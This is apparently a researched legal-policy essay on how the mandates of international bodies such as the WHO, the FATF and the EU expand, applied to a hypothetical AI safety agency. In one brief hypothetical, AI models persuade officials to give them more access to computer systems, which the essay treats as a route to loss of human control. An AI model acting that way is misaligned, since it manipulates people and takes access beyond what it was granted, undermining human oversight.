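Few of these disputes reach a judge. The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and specialized agencies can ask about questions within their own fields if the Assembly has authorized them. Individual governments, developers and researchers cannot request one. Opponents of an expansion therefore need a request from a body that may have just outvoted them, and the majority seldom has a reason to ask the Court whether the expansion was lawful.

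A majority that favors a broad reading of the charter sometimes agrees to let judges review it. Most of the ILO's governing body thought the organization could regulate bakery owners, but it still referred the employers' question to the judges, while declaring that this set no precedent. In the Danube dispute, Romania and its three opponents jointly drafted the questions for the judges.

A charter can also let members take disputes with each other to court, as the WHO's constitution does. The example charter does not, and if governments created the agency outside the UN system, it might have no access to the International Court of Justice. Its own organs would then make both the initial and the final decisions about what their powers are.

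Members can also change what a charter means by the way they apply it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties" about its meaning. In the WHO case, the International Court of Justice looked for such practice and found reports on the health effects of nuclear weapons, but nothing on their legality. The WHO's request for an opinion did not count, because members had adopted it over opposition as soon as the question of legality came up.

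The Danube commission's past practice helped its case more. The Permanent Court of International Justice relied partly on 36 judgments the commission had issued in cases from the two disputed ports. Judge Didrik Nyholm, who agreed with the result, remarked that the river's navigation regulations had "lived their own life" and were sometimes inconsistent with the treaties they were based on.

An agency that quietly does something for twenty years may thus have a better legal case than one that narrowly wins a vote to do it. A government that objects can best defend itself by protesting early and on the record. When the General Assembly created a peacekeeping force in 1956, France and the Soviet Union denied that it had the power to do so. Gadkowski concludes that, because of such objections, nobody could treat the power as one members had accepted by custom. Members who do agree can avoid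 the uncertainty by openly adopting new rules, as WHO members did with the International Health Regulations.

### Three measures under the example charter

The example charter tells the agency to "prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI" and allows "all measures necessary to that end". No court has ruled on a charter like this one, so the table estimates the results for three measures under the WHO opinion's strict approach, Hackworth's test and the presumption from *Certain Expenses*.

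| Measure | WHO opinion | Hackworth's test | 1962 presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a training run | Allowed, at least with the host state's consent | Allowed if testing needs it; forced entry doubtful | Allowed, though forced entry is open to challenge |
| Banning a research paper | Uncertain | Probably not allowed | Probably allowed unless a state shows otherwise |
| Ordering a chatbot to refuse political persuasion | Probably not allowed | Not allowed | Uncertain |

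A training run is the computation that produces a model, and an agency could hardly prevent harm from models it could not examine. The Danube commission's right of supervision is a useful precedent. The old cases do not settle the harder question of whether a government could refuse to let inspectors into a data centre. The government would argue that general words cannot override its sovereignty, and the agency would answer that "all measures" is an express grant, so nothing has to be presumed.

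Hackworth's test also works less well on the example charter than on most others, because it ties implied powers to express ones, and this charter's only express power is to do whatever is necessary. A judge who wanted to limit the agency would have to rely almost entirely on the word "necessary".

Suppose the research paper comes from a university team that has found a way to remove a frontier model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The subject is clearly within the agency's purpose. Badawi Pasha's objection would still apply, because the agency might get the same protection by delaying publication until developers had fixed the fault, or by asking the team to leave out a few steps. It is also unclear whether the agency could give the team orders, since treaties normally bind states and the example charter doesn't mention orders to private authors. The ILO precedent would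 let the agency draft a ban and propose it to governments, which could refuse.

The chatbot order has the weakest link to the charter's purpose. Changing someone's vote is not a catastrophe, so the agency would have to argue that AI persuasion might bring to power a government that abolished safety rules, and that a disaster might follow. The WHO's argument from nuclear war to ill health was much shorter, and it failed. An order against models that talk officials into giving them more access to computer systems would have a better chance, since that could lead directly to a loss of human control.

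Judges would have fewer grounds for limiting the agency than they had for limiting the WHO. The example charter doesn't list the agency's functions, and an agency outside the UN system would have no division of work with other agencies to respect. But preventing "catastrophic harm" is a far narrower purpose than the WHO's, which is the highest possible level of health. The greater risk might be that practice widens the charter's meaning. If the agency issued the chatbot order anyway and every member enforced it for ten years without protest, the agency's lawyers could argue that the members had agreed on a wider meaning of "catastrophic harm". They could cite the WHO opinion, because the judges in that case looked for this kind of agreement.

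## How a crisis widens a mandate: health emergencies and financial crime

When a disaster falls outside an organization's existing rules, governments may agree to widen its mandate openly. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, members of the WHO replaced the list of three diseases in its rules with a definition that covers almost any threat to health. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, added terrorist financing to its mandate about seven weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FATF's standards, unlike the WHO's rules, are not legally binding, but the FATF has usually put more pressure on governments to comply.

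### From three diseases to almost any hazard

The International Health Regulations are the WHO's rules on diseases that spread between countries. Members adopted them in 1951 and gave them their present name in 1969. Fidler (2004) explains in *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations* that governments had to report outbreaks only of listed diseases, originally six. After members removed smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated, from the list, only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left.

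The list also protected trade. For each disease, the Regulations set the strictest measures a government could impose on travellers and goods from an affected country. A country that reported cholera therefore knew what its trading partners were allowed to do, although many went further.

SARS, a new respiratory disease, was not on the list, so none of the more than two dozen countries it reached had a duty under the Regulations to report it. The WHO's members had already ordered a revision of the rules in 1995, partly because the list was so short, but a first draft in 1998 won little support. After SARS, they asked for a final text in time for their 2005 meeting and adopted it there. The epidemic revived a project that officials had been working on for eight years, so the drafts already in circulation when a crisis comes may strongly influence the rules that follow.

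The 2004 draft defined disease as an illness with "biological, chemical or radiological sources". Negotiators replaced this with an even broader phrase, "irrespective of origin or source". They also defined a public health risk as the likelihood of an event that may harm the health of populations, with an emphasis on events that may spread internationally or pose a serious and direct danger.

Governments that had accepted the duty to report disagreed about what it covered. The United States recorded its understanding that the duty included accidental and deliberate releases of chemical and radionuclear materials as well as natural outbreaks. Iran objected that most members had rejected this interpretation during the negotiations.

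### Who decides that there is an emergency

Under the 2005 Regulations, a health ministry that learns of an event asks whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments must report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and new types of human influenza whatever the answers.

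The WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and a committee of experts, but can declare an emergency even if the government objects. The WHO can also act on reports from journalists or doctors, after asking the government to verify them.

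After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. Fidler links this power to the end of the closed list of diseases. The old Regulations could set maximum measures for plague in advance, but nobody can do that for an unknown disease, so the WHO needed authority to give advice case by case. Members had set out to broaden what the Regulations covered, and this required them to expand the WHO's powers.

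They kept those powers weak. The recommendations are "non-binding", according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they cannot continue beyond the second annual assembly after the declaration.

Practice has still changed a little. In May 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He said that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the expert committee (WHO, 2026). The Regulations seem to allow this when the affected governments agree, because the committee then has to advise only on the recommendations. The committee gave its advice within days.

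### Nine emergencies, all caused by viruses

By May 2026, Directors-General had declared nine emergencies:

| Year declared | Emergency |
|---|---|
| 2009 | H1N1 influenza |
| 2014 | Polio |
| 2014 | Ebola in West Africa |
| 2016 | Zika |
| 2019 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| 2020 | COVID-19 |
| 2022 | Mpox |
| 2024 | Mpox, after a new variant spread |
| 2026 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda |

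None of the nine public health emergencies declared by the World Health Organization was chemical or nuclear. Mental Floss' *8 Times the World Health Organization Declared a Public Health Emergency* notes this about the first eight, and the ninth is also viral. Directors-General have declared emergencies sparingly even for infectious diseases. *Public health emergencies of international concern*, a review covering 2007 to 2020, found several emerging diseases for which they made no declaration.

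The clearest opportunity to use the wider scope came in March 2011, when a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The accident was serious and unusual, and several countries restricted imports of Japanese food, so it appears to have easily met the test for notification. The WHO's Director-General did not declare an emergency. The WHO advised on food safety and later published estimates of radiation doses and cancer risks, while the IAEA took the lead on the accident itself.

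The Regulations encourage this division of work. The WHO must immediately pass to the IAEA any notification that concerns the IAEA's field, and it coordinates with other bodies when they have the main responsibility. An AI agency might have no comparable body to defer to.

Emergency declarations are also only part of how the WHO has used its scope. In 2010, for example, its outbreak bulletins covered mass lead poisoning from gold mining in northern Nigeria. But the WHO has done far less on chemical and nuclear hazards than the wider definition permits. A future Director-General could still declare an emergency over a chemical leak without asking members for a new mandate.

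The definition has also brought benefits. COVID-19 was as new in 2020 as SARS had been in 2003, but this time governments had a duty to report it and the WHO had a procedure for responding.

### The attempt to widen the Regulations again

After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 amendments to the Regulations. Article 2 limits the Regulations to responses that are "commensurate with and restricted to public health risks". One amendment would have changed "public health risks" to "all risks with a potential to impact public health".

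The expert committee that reviewed the proposals doubted that this would make the article clearer. WHO's *Reference document* records that committee members thought the existing definition already covered every kind of hazard. That is probably right about hazards such as chemicals and radiation, but the definition requires an "event", meaning an outbreak or an occurrence that could cause disease. Poverty is a risk with a potential to affect public health, but it is hard to call it an event. The new phrase could have weakened this restriction, although Article 2 would still have referred to the international spread of disease.

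In June 2024 members added preparation for outbreaks to the purposes in Article 2 and left the rest of its wording unchanged. They also created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and restricted it to communicable diseases. Some governments had proposed deleting "non-binding" from the definition of recommendations, but the expert committee advised against this and members kept the word.

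During an emergency, the WHO must now also work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines and other health products, and coordinate the mechanisms that distribute them. An annex now requires governments to develop the capacity for "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation". Switzerland entered a reservation to this passage, citing freedom of expression. The annex gives the WHO no power to remove anything from the internet, but it brings speech into rules that originally dealt with diseases such as cholera and plague.

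### The American rejection and the right to opt out

The United States rejected the amendments to the WHO's International Health Regulations on July 18, 2025, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the amendments' terminology "vague and broad". They objected that the amendments expanded the WHO's role, threatened national sovereignty and free speech, and compelled countries to adopt digital health documents. In a video quoted in The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations*, Kennedy also warned of "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship".

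Some of these objections have more support in the text than others. The amendments did add tasks, and they don't define "misinformation", so a government could use the annex to justify censorship at home. But the rules on certificates still provide for paper documents. HHS's press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) made the weakest claim, warning that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. The WHO can only recommend measures under the Regulations, and the separate WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 expressly denies it the power to impose lockdowns.

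The American decision also shows that members can refuse an expansion without leaving. An amendment binds every state that does not reject it within a fixed period, which members shortened from eighteen months to ten in 2022. A state that rejects an amendment keeps the earlier rules and can withdraw its rejection later. By the end of 2025, eleven states had rejected the 2024 amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had not yet approved them.

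Under this procedure, members that have been notified and don't object by a deadline are treated as having consented. Members can also end up under different rules. For example, Tedros decided that the 2026 Ebola outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, a category that some states had never accepted.

### Financial standards without a treaty

The leaders of the Group of Seven created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It has about forty members and no founding treaty. Officials agree on recommendations, then teams from other governments grade each country's laws and how well they work. The FATF publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks then check customers from those countries more closely, which makes trade and borrowing harder. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards, although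 most had no vote on them.

The subjects covered by the FATF have grown steadily:

| Year | New subject | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Laundering of drug money | The Group of Seven's request the year before |
| 1996 | Laundering of money from other serious crimes | A review of the first standards |
| 2001 | Terrorist financing | The September 11 attacks |
| 2008 | Financing of the spread of weapons of mass destruction, with a full standard in 2012 | UN sanctions, including those on North Korea and Iran |
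| 2018 | Virtual assets, such as Bitcoin | Growth of the market and pressure from the Group of Twenty |

Only the step in 2001 followed a sudden disaster. The others came from reviews, sanctions and a new technology, so the FATF might well have grown considerably without any crisis. But September 11 exposed a gap in its rules, which were designed to find the criminal proceeds that money launderers hide. Terrorists can also use legally earned money, such as a donation from someone's salary, and those rules could miss it entirely.

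This difference brought charities into the FATF's work. In October 2001, its members adopted eight special recommendations. In one of them, they described non-profit organizations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists and said governments should make sure that nobody could misuse them. The recommendation applied to the whole sector, including the many organizations with no plausible connection to terrorism.

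Banks and governments both overreacted. Suppose a small charity that sends aid to Syria earns its bank $2,000 a year in fees, but checking its transfers costs the bank $5,000. The bank loses $3,000 a year and risks a fine if it makes a mistake, so it closes the account. No official ordered this, and the charity may have nobody to appeal to.

Governments could also use the standard to justify controls they already wanted. In December 2020, after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also expanded audits of associations and let the interior minister suspend association staff who faced terrorism charges. The FATF later urged Turkey not to disrupt legitimate charities. The evaluation gave the government a respectable reason for the law, though it is hard to know how much of it Turkey would have passed anyway.

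Non-profits organized and lobbied for change. In 2016 the FATF dropped its claim that the sector was particularly vulnerable and told governments to concentrate on the organizations actually at risk. In a 2021 review, it acknowledged that its standards had contributed to non-profits being unduly targeted and to banks refusing to serve some customers. In 2023 members revised the standard again to require proportionate measures. The first correction had taken fifteen years, and it narrowed the measures but left non-profits within the FATF's scope. Members had originally given the FATF a temporary mandate, which they kept renewing until they made it open-ended in 2019.

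### How an open definition replaces a closed list

The two histories suggest how a crisis widens a mandate. A disaster falls outside the mandate's list or narrow definition, and the restriction that once made the mandate acceptable now looks like the reason nobody acted. Adding only the new danger to the list would leave governments exposed to the next surprise, so they choose open wording. That wording stays because every organization that works under it has a reason to keep it and nobody wants to be blamed for the next gap.

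The evidence for the last step is fairly strong. WHO members kept the open definition of 2005 through a full renegotiation, even though no Director-General had used it to declare a chemical or nuclear emergency. The evidence for the middle step is weaker, because crises do not always lead to open wording. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It lists the facilities and activities it covers, such as reactors and the transport of nuclear fuel. Negotiators can therefore write a closed list even under pressure, at least when the danger is familiar enough to describe, but the dangers of AI may be harder to describe.

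Suppose governments adopt the example charter with an annex that limits "catastrophic harm" to engineered pandemics, nuclear attacks and loss of human control over a frontier model. Three years later, criminals use a freely available model to shut down hospitals and ports in twelve countries, and several hundred people die. The agency has no authority to respond, because the annex does not cover cyberattacks and the model is well behind the frontier.

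At an emergency meeting, members replace the annex with "any AI-related event that may cause serious harm across borders, irrespective of the model used". They also copy the WHO's four questions for deciding which events governments must report. The table applies these questions to the attack and two later events.

| Event | Serious? | Unusual? | Likely to cross borders? | Likely to restrict travel or trade? |
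|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospitals and ports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forged video that starts a run on a bank | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Fault in an accounting assistant that miscalculates customs duties | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Governments would have to report all three, because two positive answers are enough to require a report. The agency would then have a role in speech and ordinary software, although nobody at the emergency meeting had argued for either.

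What happened next would depend on the agency's powers. If it could only give advice, as the WHO does, the forged video might lead to a report and recommendations that governments could ignore. If it graded countries as the FATF does, it could bring about restrictions even without the power to give orders. A government that feared a bad grade might require a licence from anyone who publishes a model, and cloud companies might then drop small open-source projects for the same reason that banks dropped small charities.

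Members could keep the open definition for reporting but let the agency act only on a closed list of dangers, with cyberattacks added. They could also make the new definition lapse after two years unless they voted to renew it. The WHO sets expiry dates for its temporary recommendations but not for its definitions. Delegates would have to ask for an expiry date at the emergency meeting, when they would be under the most pressure to show that they were not leaving another gap.

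## How limited powers grew in the European Union

Mandates can also grow without a crisis, through a series of ordinary laws. Under conferral, the European Union's version of the principle of speciality, member states keep every power that the treaties do not give the Union (Article 5, Treaty on European Union). Yet the Union has capped mobile roaming charges, banned most trade in seal products and written safety rules for AI models. According to Velyvyte (2023), the political scientist Mark Pollack coined the term "competence creep" in 1994 for this kind of growth.

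### Two powers defined by their aims

Most EU powers cover a named subject, often with firm limits. For example, the EU may support national health policies, but it may not harmonize national health laws, which would mean replacing them with a common one.

The treaties define two other powers by their aims. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Union harmonize national rules to improve the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital can move freely. It excludes only tax, the free movement of people and employees' rights. Article 352 lets the Union act when this is necessary to reach one of the treaties' objectives and no other article provides the power.

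Article 352 is closer than Article 114 to the example charter's "all measures necessary", but the Union has used it much less. Garben (2017), in *Competence Creep Revisited*, counted only about 14 acts under Article 352 since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, none of them prominent. The voting rule seems to have mattered more than the wording. Article 352 requires every government to agree, and the German Constitutional Court also requires both chambers of Germany's parliament to approve each use. Article 114 needs only a qualified majority of governments, now 55 per cent of states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, together with the European Parliament's approval. Since Lisbon, the Union has also been unable to use Article 352 to harmonize laws where another article forbids it.

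Suppose France requires chatbots to refuse medical questions from children and Poland does not. A developer that sells in both countries needs two versions of its product. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, calls this difference a barrier to trade and drafts a single rule for all member states. The Union gained the power to make this rule because France had regulated the subject first. The rule has to settle what chatbots may tell children about medicine, so its drafters are making health policy and regulating speech. They could adopt the French requirement, omit it as Poland does, or write a stricter one.

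### The tobacco judgment of 2000

In 1998 the Union used its internal market power to ban nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany, which had opposed the ban, challenged it in court, and in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000) the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the whole law. *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (Weatherill, 2011) notes that the Court had never before annulled a harmonizing law for going beyond the Union's powers. Until 1987 such laws had needed unanimity, so no government could be outvoted and then sue.

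The judges held that the treaty gave the Union no "general power to regulate the internal market". A law must genuinely aim to improve the market. Obstacles to trade must exist or be likely, so differences between national rules that might in theory obstruct trade are not enough. Any distortion of competition must be appreciable, because otherwise, the judges wrote, the Union's powers would be "practically unlimited".

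The judges accepted that a ban on tobacco advertising in magazines could help trade, because countries with strict rules might begin to block foreign magazines that carried it. But they found that a ban on advertising on posters, ashtrays and café parasols did nothing to help trade in those products. The law also let each country set stricter rules, so a product that complied with the law could still be shut out of some national markets.

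The judgment left legislators a great deal of freedom. Once a law meets the market test, public health can be "a decisive factor" in what it requires. The treaty therefore bars the Union from harmonizing health laws under its health power, but the Union can still pass market laws that have far-reaching effects on health.

### How the test became easier to meet

The Court upheld most of the laws that governments and companies challenged over the next ten years:

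| Year of judgment | Law | The Court's view of its connection with the market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Health warnings and tar limits for cigarettes | Countries were likely to adopt different rules | Upheld |
| 2004 | Ban on snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, outside Sweden | National bans already differed and more were likely | Upheld |
| 2006 | Narrower ban on tobacco advertising | Printed media crossed borders in large numbers | Upheld |
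| 2006 | Transfer of air passengers' data to US authorities | The transfer concerned public security | Annulled |
| 2009 | Duty on phone and internet companies to keep records for criminal investigations | National duties on these companies differed | Upheld |
| 2010 | Cap on mobile roaming charges | Countries were likely to cap prices in different ways | Upheld |

The second advertising ban left out posters and ashtrays. Germany sued again and lost, partly because the Court no longer required every situation a law covered to have an actual link with cross-border trade.

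Weatherill argues that the Court's case law has become a "drafting guide". The Court requires that obstacles to trade be "likely", so legislators say they are in the recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of a law, and the Court then cites the recitals as evidence. In the roaming case, the Court accepted that national governments were likely to cap charges themselves. But a national cap would have hurt a country's own phone companies and mostly helped foreign visitors, so governments had little reason to adopt one.

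Weatherill blames the treaty more than the judges. The idea of an internal market is very broad, and a court can hardly disprove a prediction about future national laws. The case law also encourages broad drafting, because a ban on one product is easier to defend as part of a scheme that frees trade in other products. A ban on one type of AI model would similarly be easier to defend as part of a law on all AI.

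The Court has sometimes been stricter about rights than about powers. In 2014 it annulled the data retention law it had upheld in 2009, ruling that the law violated people's privacy.

### Pay, a subject the treaty excludes

The treaty article on social policy excludes pay from the powers it gives the Union. In 2022 the Union nevertheless adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages, and Denmark, supported by Sweden, asked the Court to annul it. An Advocate General, a member of the Court who gives independent opinions on cases, recommended annulling the whole directive.

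*Judgment of the Court in Case C-19/23* (2025) annulled only two provisions of the minimum wage directive. One listed criteria, such as purchasing power and productivity, that governments had to consider when setting a statutory minimum wage. The other prevented governments that automatically index the minimum wage from letting it fall. The Court held that the exclusion of pay from EU powers covered only "direct interference" in setting pay, not every measure that affects it. The rest of the directive survived, including its provisions to promote collective bargaining over wages.

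The exclusion therefore had a much narrower effect than Denmark wanted. If the example charter excluded speech from the agency's powers, judges who followed this approach would probably strike down an order to delete election videos. But they might uphold a compulsory safety test that made developers more cautious about political answers.

### Emergency powers for a financial regulator

Article 114 can also support new powers for an EU agency. In 2012, after the financial crisis, the Union let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling, which means selling shares one has borrowed or not yet acquired in the hope that their price will fall. ESMA's emergency decisions could override those of national regulators. The United Kingdom, then a member, had opposed this power and asked the Court to annul it.

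In *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013), Niilo Jääskinen agreed with the United Kingdom that Article 114 was the wrong legal basis. He argued that letting an EU agency overrule a national regulator replaces national decisions rather than harmonizing them. He suggested using Article 352 instead, which would have required every government's consent.

The Court disagreed in *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) and upheld ESMA's power, largely because the law limited it precisely. ESMA may act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability with cross-border implications, and only if national regulators have done nothing or too little. It must consider the effects on the market, notify national regulators and review each measure at least every three months. Courts can check whether it has met these conditions.

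ESMA used the power in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, to lower the threshold above which investors had to report short positions. It renewed the lower threshold three times and let it lapse after a year. An EU agency with the power to stop dangerous AI training runs could probably pass the same test if its founding law set similar conditions, but the example charter sets none.

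### The legal bases of the AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) follows the same steps as the chatbot example. According to its recitals, some member states had already explored national rules on AI, and differences between such rules could fragment the market. The Act therefore sets uniform rules, which must provide a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". It also guarantees free movement, which the 1998 tobacco law did not, by stopping member states from restricting AI further unless the Act explicitly allows them to.

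The Act has two legal bases. Article 16, on personal data, supports only a few limits on how police use AI, such as those on remote biometric identification. Article 114 supports the rest of the Act, including the ban on social scoring and the duties of companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The market argument is stronger for some of these rules than for others. A company that sells a hiring tool in 27 countries clearly benefits from one set of rules. But a duty to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would make sense even if only one country had an AI industry. The Court would probably still accept that duty, because 27 different national tests of the same model would obstruct trade, and safety could then be the decisive reason for the rule.

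Marušić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, argues that Article 114 once served to open a common market and now serves to build a regulated one, with fundamental rights among its objectives. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog, in *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act* (2024), gives the European Media Freedom Act as another example of a market law that is mainly about democracy. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights protection can fail if the law ignores the differences between them. For example, an inspector can test a machine's brakes before anyone buys it, but whether a hiring tool discriminates may depend on who uses it and how.

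In July 2026 the Union amended the Act on the basis of Article 114 alone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. In the recitals, the Union justifies the ban mostly on grounds of sexual violence, dignity and children's rights, with legal clarity for companies as a further reason. It acknowledges that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but argues that this is justified. Few people would defend the banned systems, but the Union has used a power over trade to decide what AI may produce.

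The same amendment extended direct supervision by the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to AI systems built into very large online platforms. It also eased other rules, for example by narrowing the definition of a "safety component" so that fewer products count as high-risk.

The EU treaties still leave national security to each member state alone, and the AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

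### Did anyone vote for this?

Garben thinks critics of competence creep worry too much about laws like these. Governments and the directly elected European Parliament vote on them in public, and national parliaments have a chance to object. The European Parliament can also seek changes to the Commission's proposals, as it did in March 2026 when it adopted amendments to the proposal that became the July law.

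Garben distinguishes five other forms of competence creep: court rulings, trade agreements, non-binding standards, economic supervision and agreements outside the EU framework. In many of these cases, no legislature makes the real decision. During the euro crisis, governments that needed loans had to accept detailed conditions on health care and pensions. Education ministers reorganized university degrees across Europe through the Bologna Process, which began with a declaration with no legal force. National governments often welcome such arrangements because they can introduce a reform at home and blame Europe for it.

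Treaty negotiators have also had chances to remove the market power. In the early 2000s, according to *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited*, members of the convention preparing a new treaty appeared to agree on keeping it, probably because the tobacco judgment had reassured them about its limits. This is good evidence that governments wanted the power, but not that they agreed to each use of it. Germany did not agree in 1998. A majority can pass a law over a member state's objection, but every member state must consent to a treaty change.

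### National parliaments and the German Constitutional Court

Under the principle of subsidiarity, also in Article 5, the Union may act in fields it shares with member states only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The Court rarely finds this an obstacle. Member states acting separately can hardly remove the differences between their national rules, so almost any law harmonizing those rules passes the test.

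National parliaments can object earlier, within eight weeks of receiving a draft law. Each country's parliament has two votes. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for drafts on policing and criminal justice, the Commission must review its draft, but it may keep it.

Parliaments reached the threshold in 2012, 2013 and 2016. The Commission withdrew the 2012 proposal, on the right to strike, but denied that it breached subsidiarity. It kept the 2013 proposal for a European public prosecutor and the 2016 proposal on workers sent temporarily to other member states. The procedure is for complaints about subsidiarity, whereas the tobacco case concerned whether the Union had the power at all. Weatherill criticizes the procedure's details but supports the idea, because he thinks political pressure can restrain the Union where judges cannot.

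The German Constitutional Court made a much more direct challenge in May 2020. The European Central Bank (ECB) had been buying government bonds to raise inflation towards its target, and the Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German court held that the ECB had not shown it had weighed this aim against the effects on savers, house prices and public debt. It also declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by reviewing the programme so lightly. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB supplied a proper justification within three months.

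The ECB provided documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the Commission began legal proceedings against Germany, then dropped them after the German government promised to respect the authority of EU law. The ruling did not reduce the ECB's powers, but it made the ECB explain its bond purchases. That mattered because the ECB is independent and no parliament votes on those purchases. But if every national court could decide what an international body may do, the body could end up with different powers in each country.

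### What an AI agency would share with the EU

The example charter, like Article 114, defines a power by its aim. EU legislators have to show that national rules obstruct trade or probably will, and the AI agency would have to show that a measure helps to prevent a catastrophe. Both claims depend on predictions that outsiders find hard to disprove. The agency's predictions would be harder to check because there would be few past catastrophes to compare them with. Its lawyers could soon learn what wording to use in the opening paragraphs of a decision to meet the requirement.

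The agency would not have a directly elected parliament, so its members' governments would make the political decisions, perhaps with little public debate. After Germany lost the vote on tobacco advertising, it could sue because the Court of Justice has compulsory jurisdiction, meaning it can hear a case without the other side's consent. The example charter does not provide for such a court.

An AI agency would probably also have weaker powers than the EU. National courts in EU countries must apply EU law even when it conflicts with national law, while the agency would usually have to rely on governments to carry out its decisions. The agency's competence creep might therefore look more like the Bologna Process, with officials agreeing on standards and then telling their parliaments that international commitments leave them no choice.

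Founders could copy ESMA's conditions into the AI agency's charter, so that the agency could act only when a threat crosses borders and national regulators have failed to address it, and would have to review its measures every three months. The Court of Justice upheld ESMA's power partly because judges could enforce those conditions, and the AI agency would also need a court that could enforce its conditions.

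## How the term "systemic risk" widens AI regulation

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk", so the reach of those duties depends on what the term means. Bank regulators used it for the danger that one firm's failure would bring down many others. EU legislators have since applied it to elections, public health and "the society as a whole". A regulator with such a broad term may be able to take on new subjects without a new law.

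### Insurers as a threat to the financial system

Before 2008, American regulators looked for systemic risk mainly in banks. Then AIG, an insurer, nearly collapsed because it had sold too much protection against bad debts, and the government rescued it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators. FSOC can designate a company that is not a bank for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve.

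The council may designate a company if serious financial distress at the company, or its size or type of business alone, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Judge Rosemary Collyer called that phrase "open to numerous interpretations" in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). Congress listed ten factors for the council to weigh, such as a company's debts and its links with other firms, plus "any other risk-related factors" the council thought appropriate. But Congress allowed the council to designate only companies with at least 85 per cent of their revenue or assets connected with financial activities.

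In December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, a large insurer. It had also designated the insurers AIG and Prudential, but only MetLife went to court, according to Business Insurance (2016).

Collyer rescinded the designation in March 2016, mainly because the council had ignored its own published guidance. It had promised there to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, and to find a threat only where the harm would inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". With MetLife, it instead assumed distress and added up what other firms had at stake. For example, it noted that the holders of $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security could lose money, but it never estimated how much.

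The council also refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that creditors can keep if a borrower does not pay. A bank that has lent $1 billion against $900 million of collateral has an exposure of $1 billion but might lose only about $100 million. The council answered that a rush to sell collateral could push down prices and hurt other firms. That worry is reasonable, but the council did not estimate this damage either. Collyer wrote, "[A] summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

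The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of that year the council had removed every designation of this kind. In 2019 the council adopted guidance committing it to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress, and in 2023 it withdrew both commitments. Congress did not change the phrase about financial stability during this period. The reach of a broad term can therefore narrow or widen depending on who interprets it and whether a court holds them to their own guidance.

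### From bank failures to elections

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 uses the term for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. At least once a year, the companies that run them must assess the systemic risks of their services and then reduce them. Legislators did not define the term, but they listed four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
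- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

In banking, a "systemic risk" threatens the financial system itself. The term has come to include harms that are systemic only in the sense that a very large service spreads them. For example, a false claim about a vaccine could reach 30 million people through one social network without causing any other network to fail.

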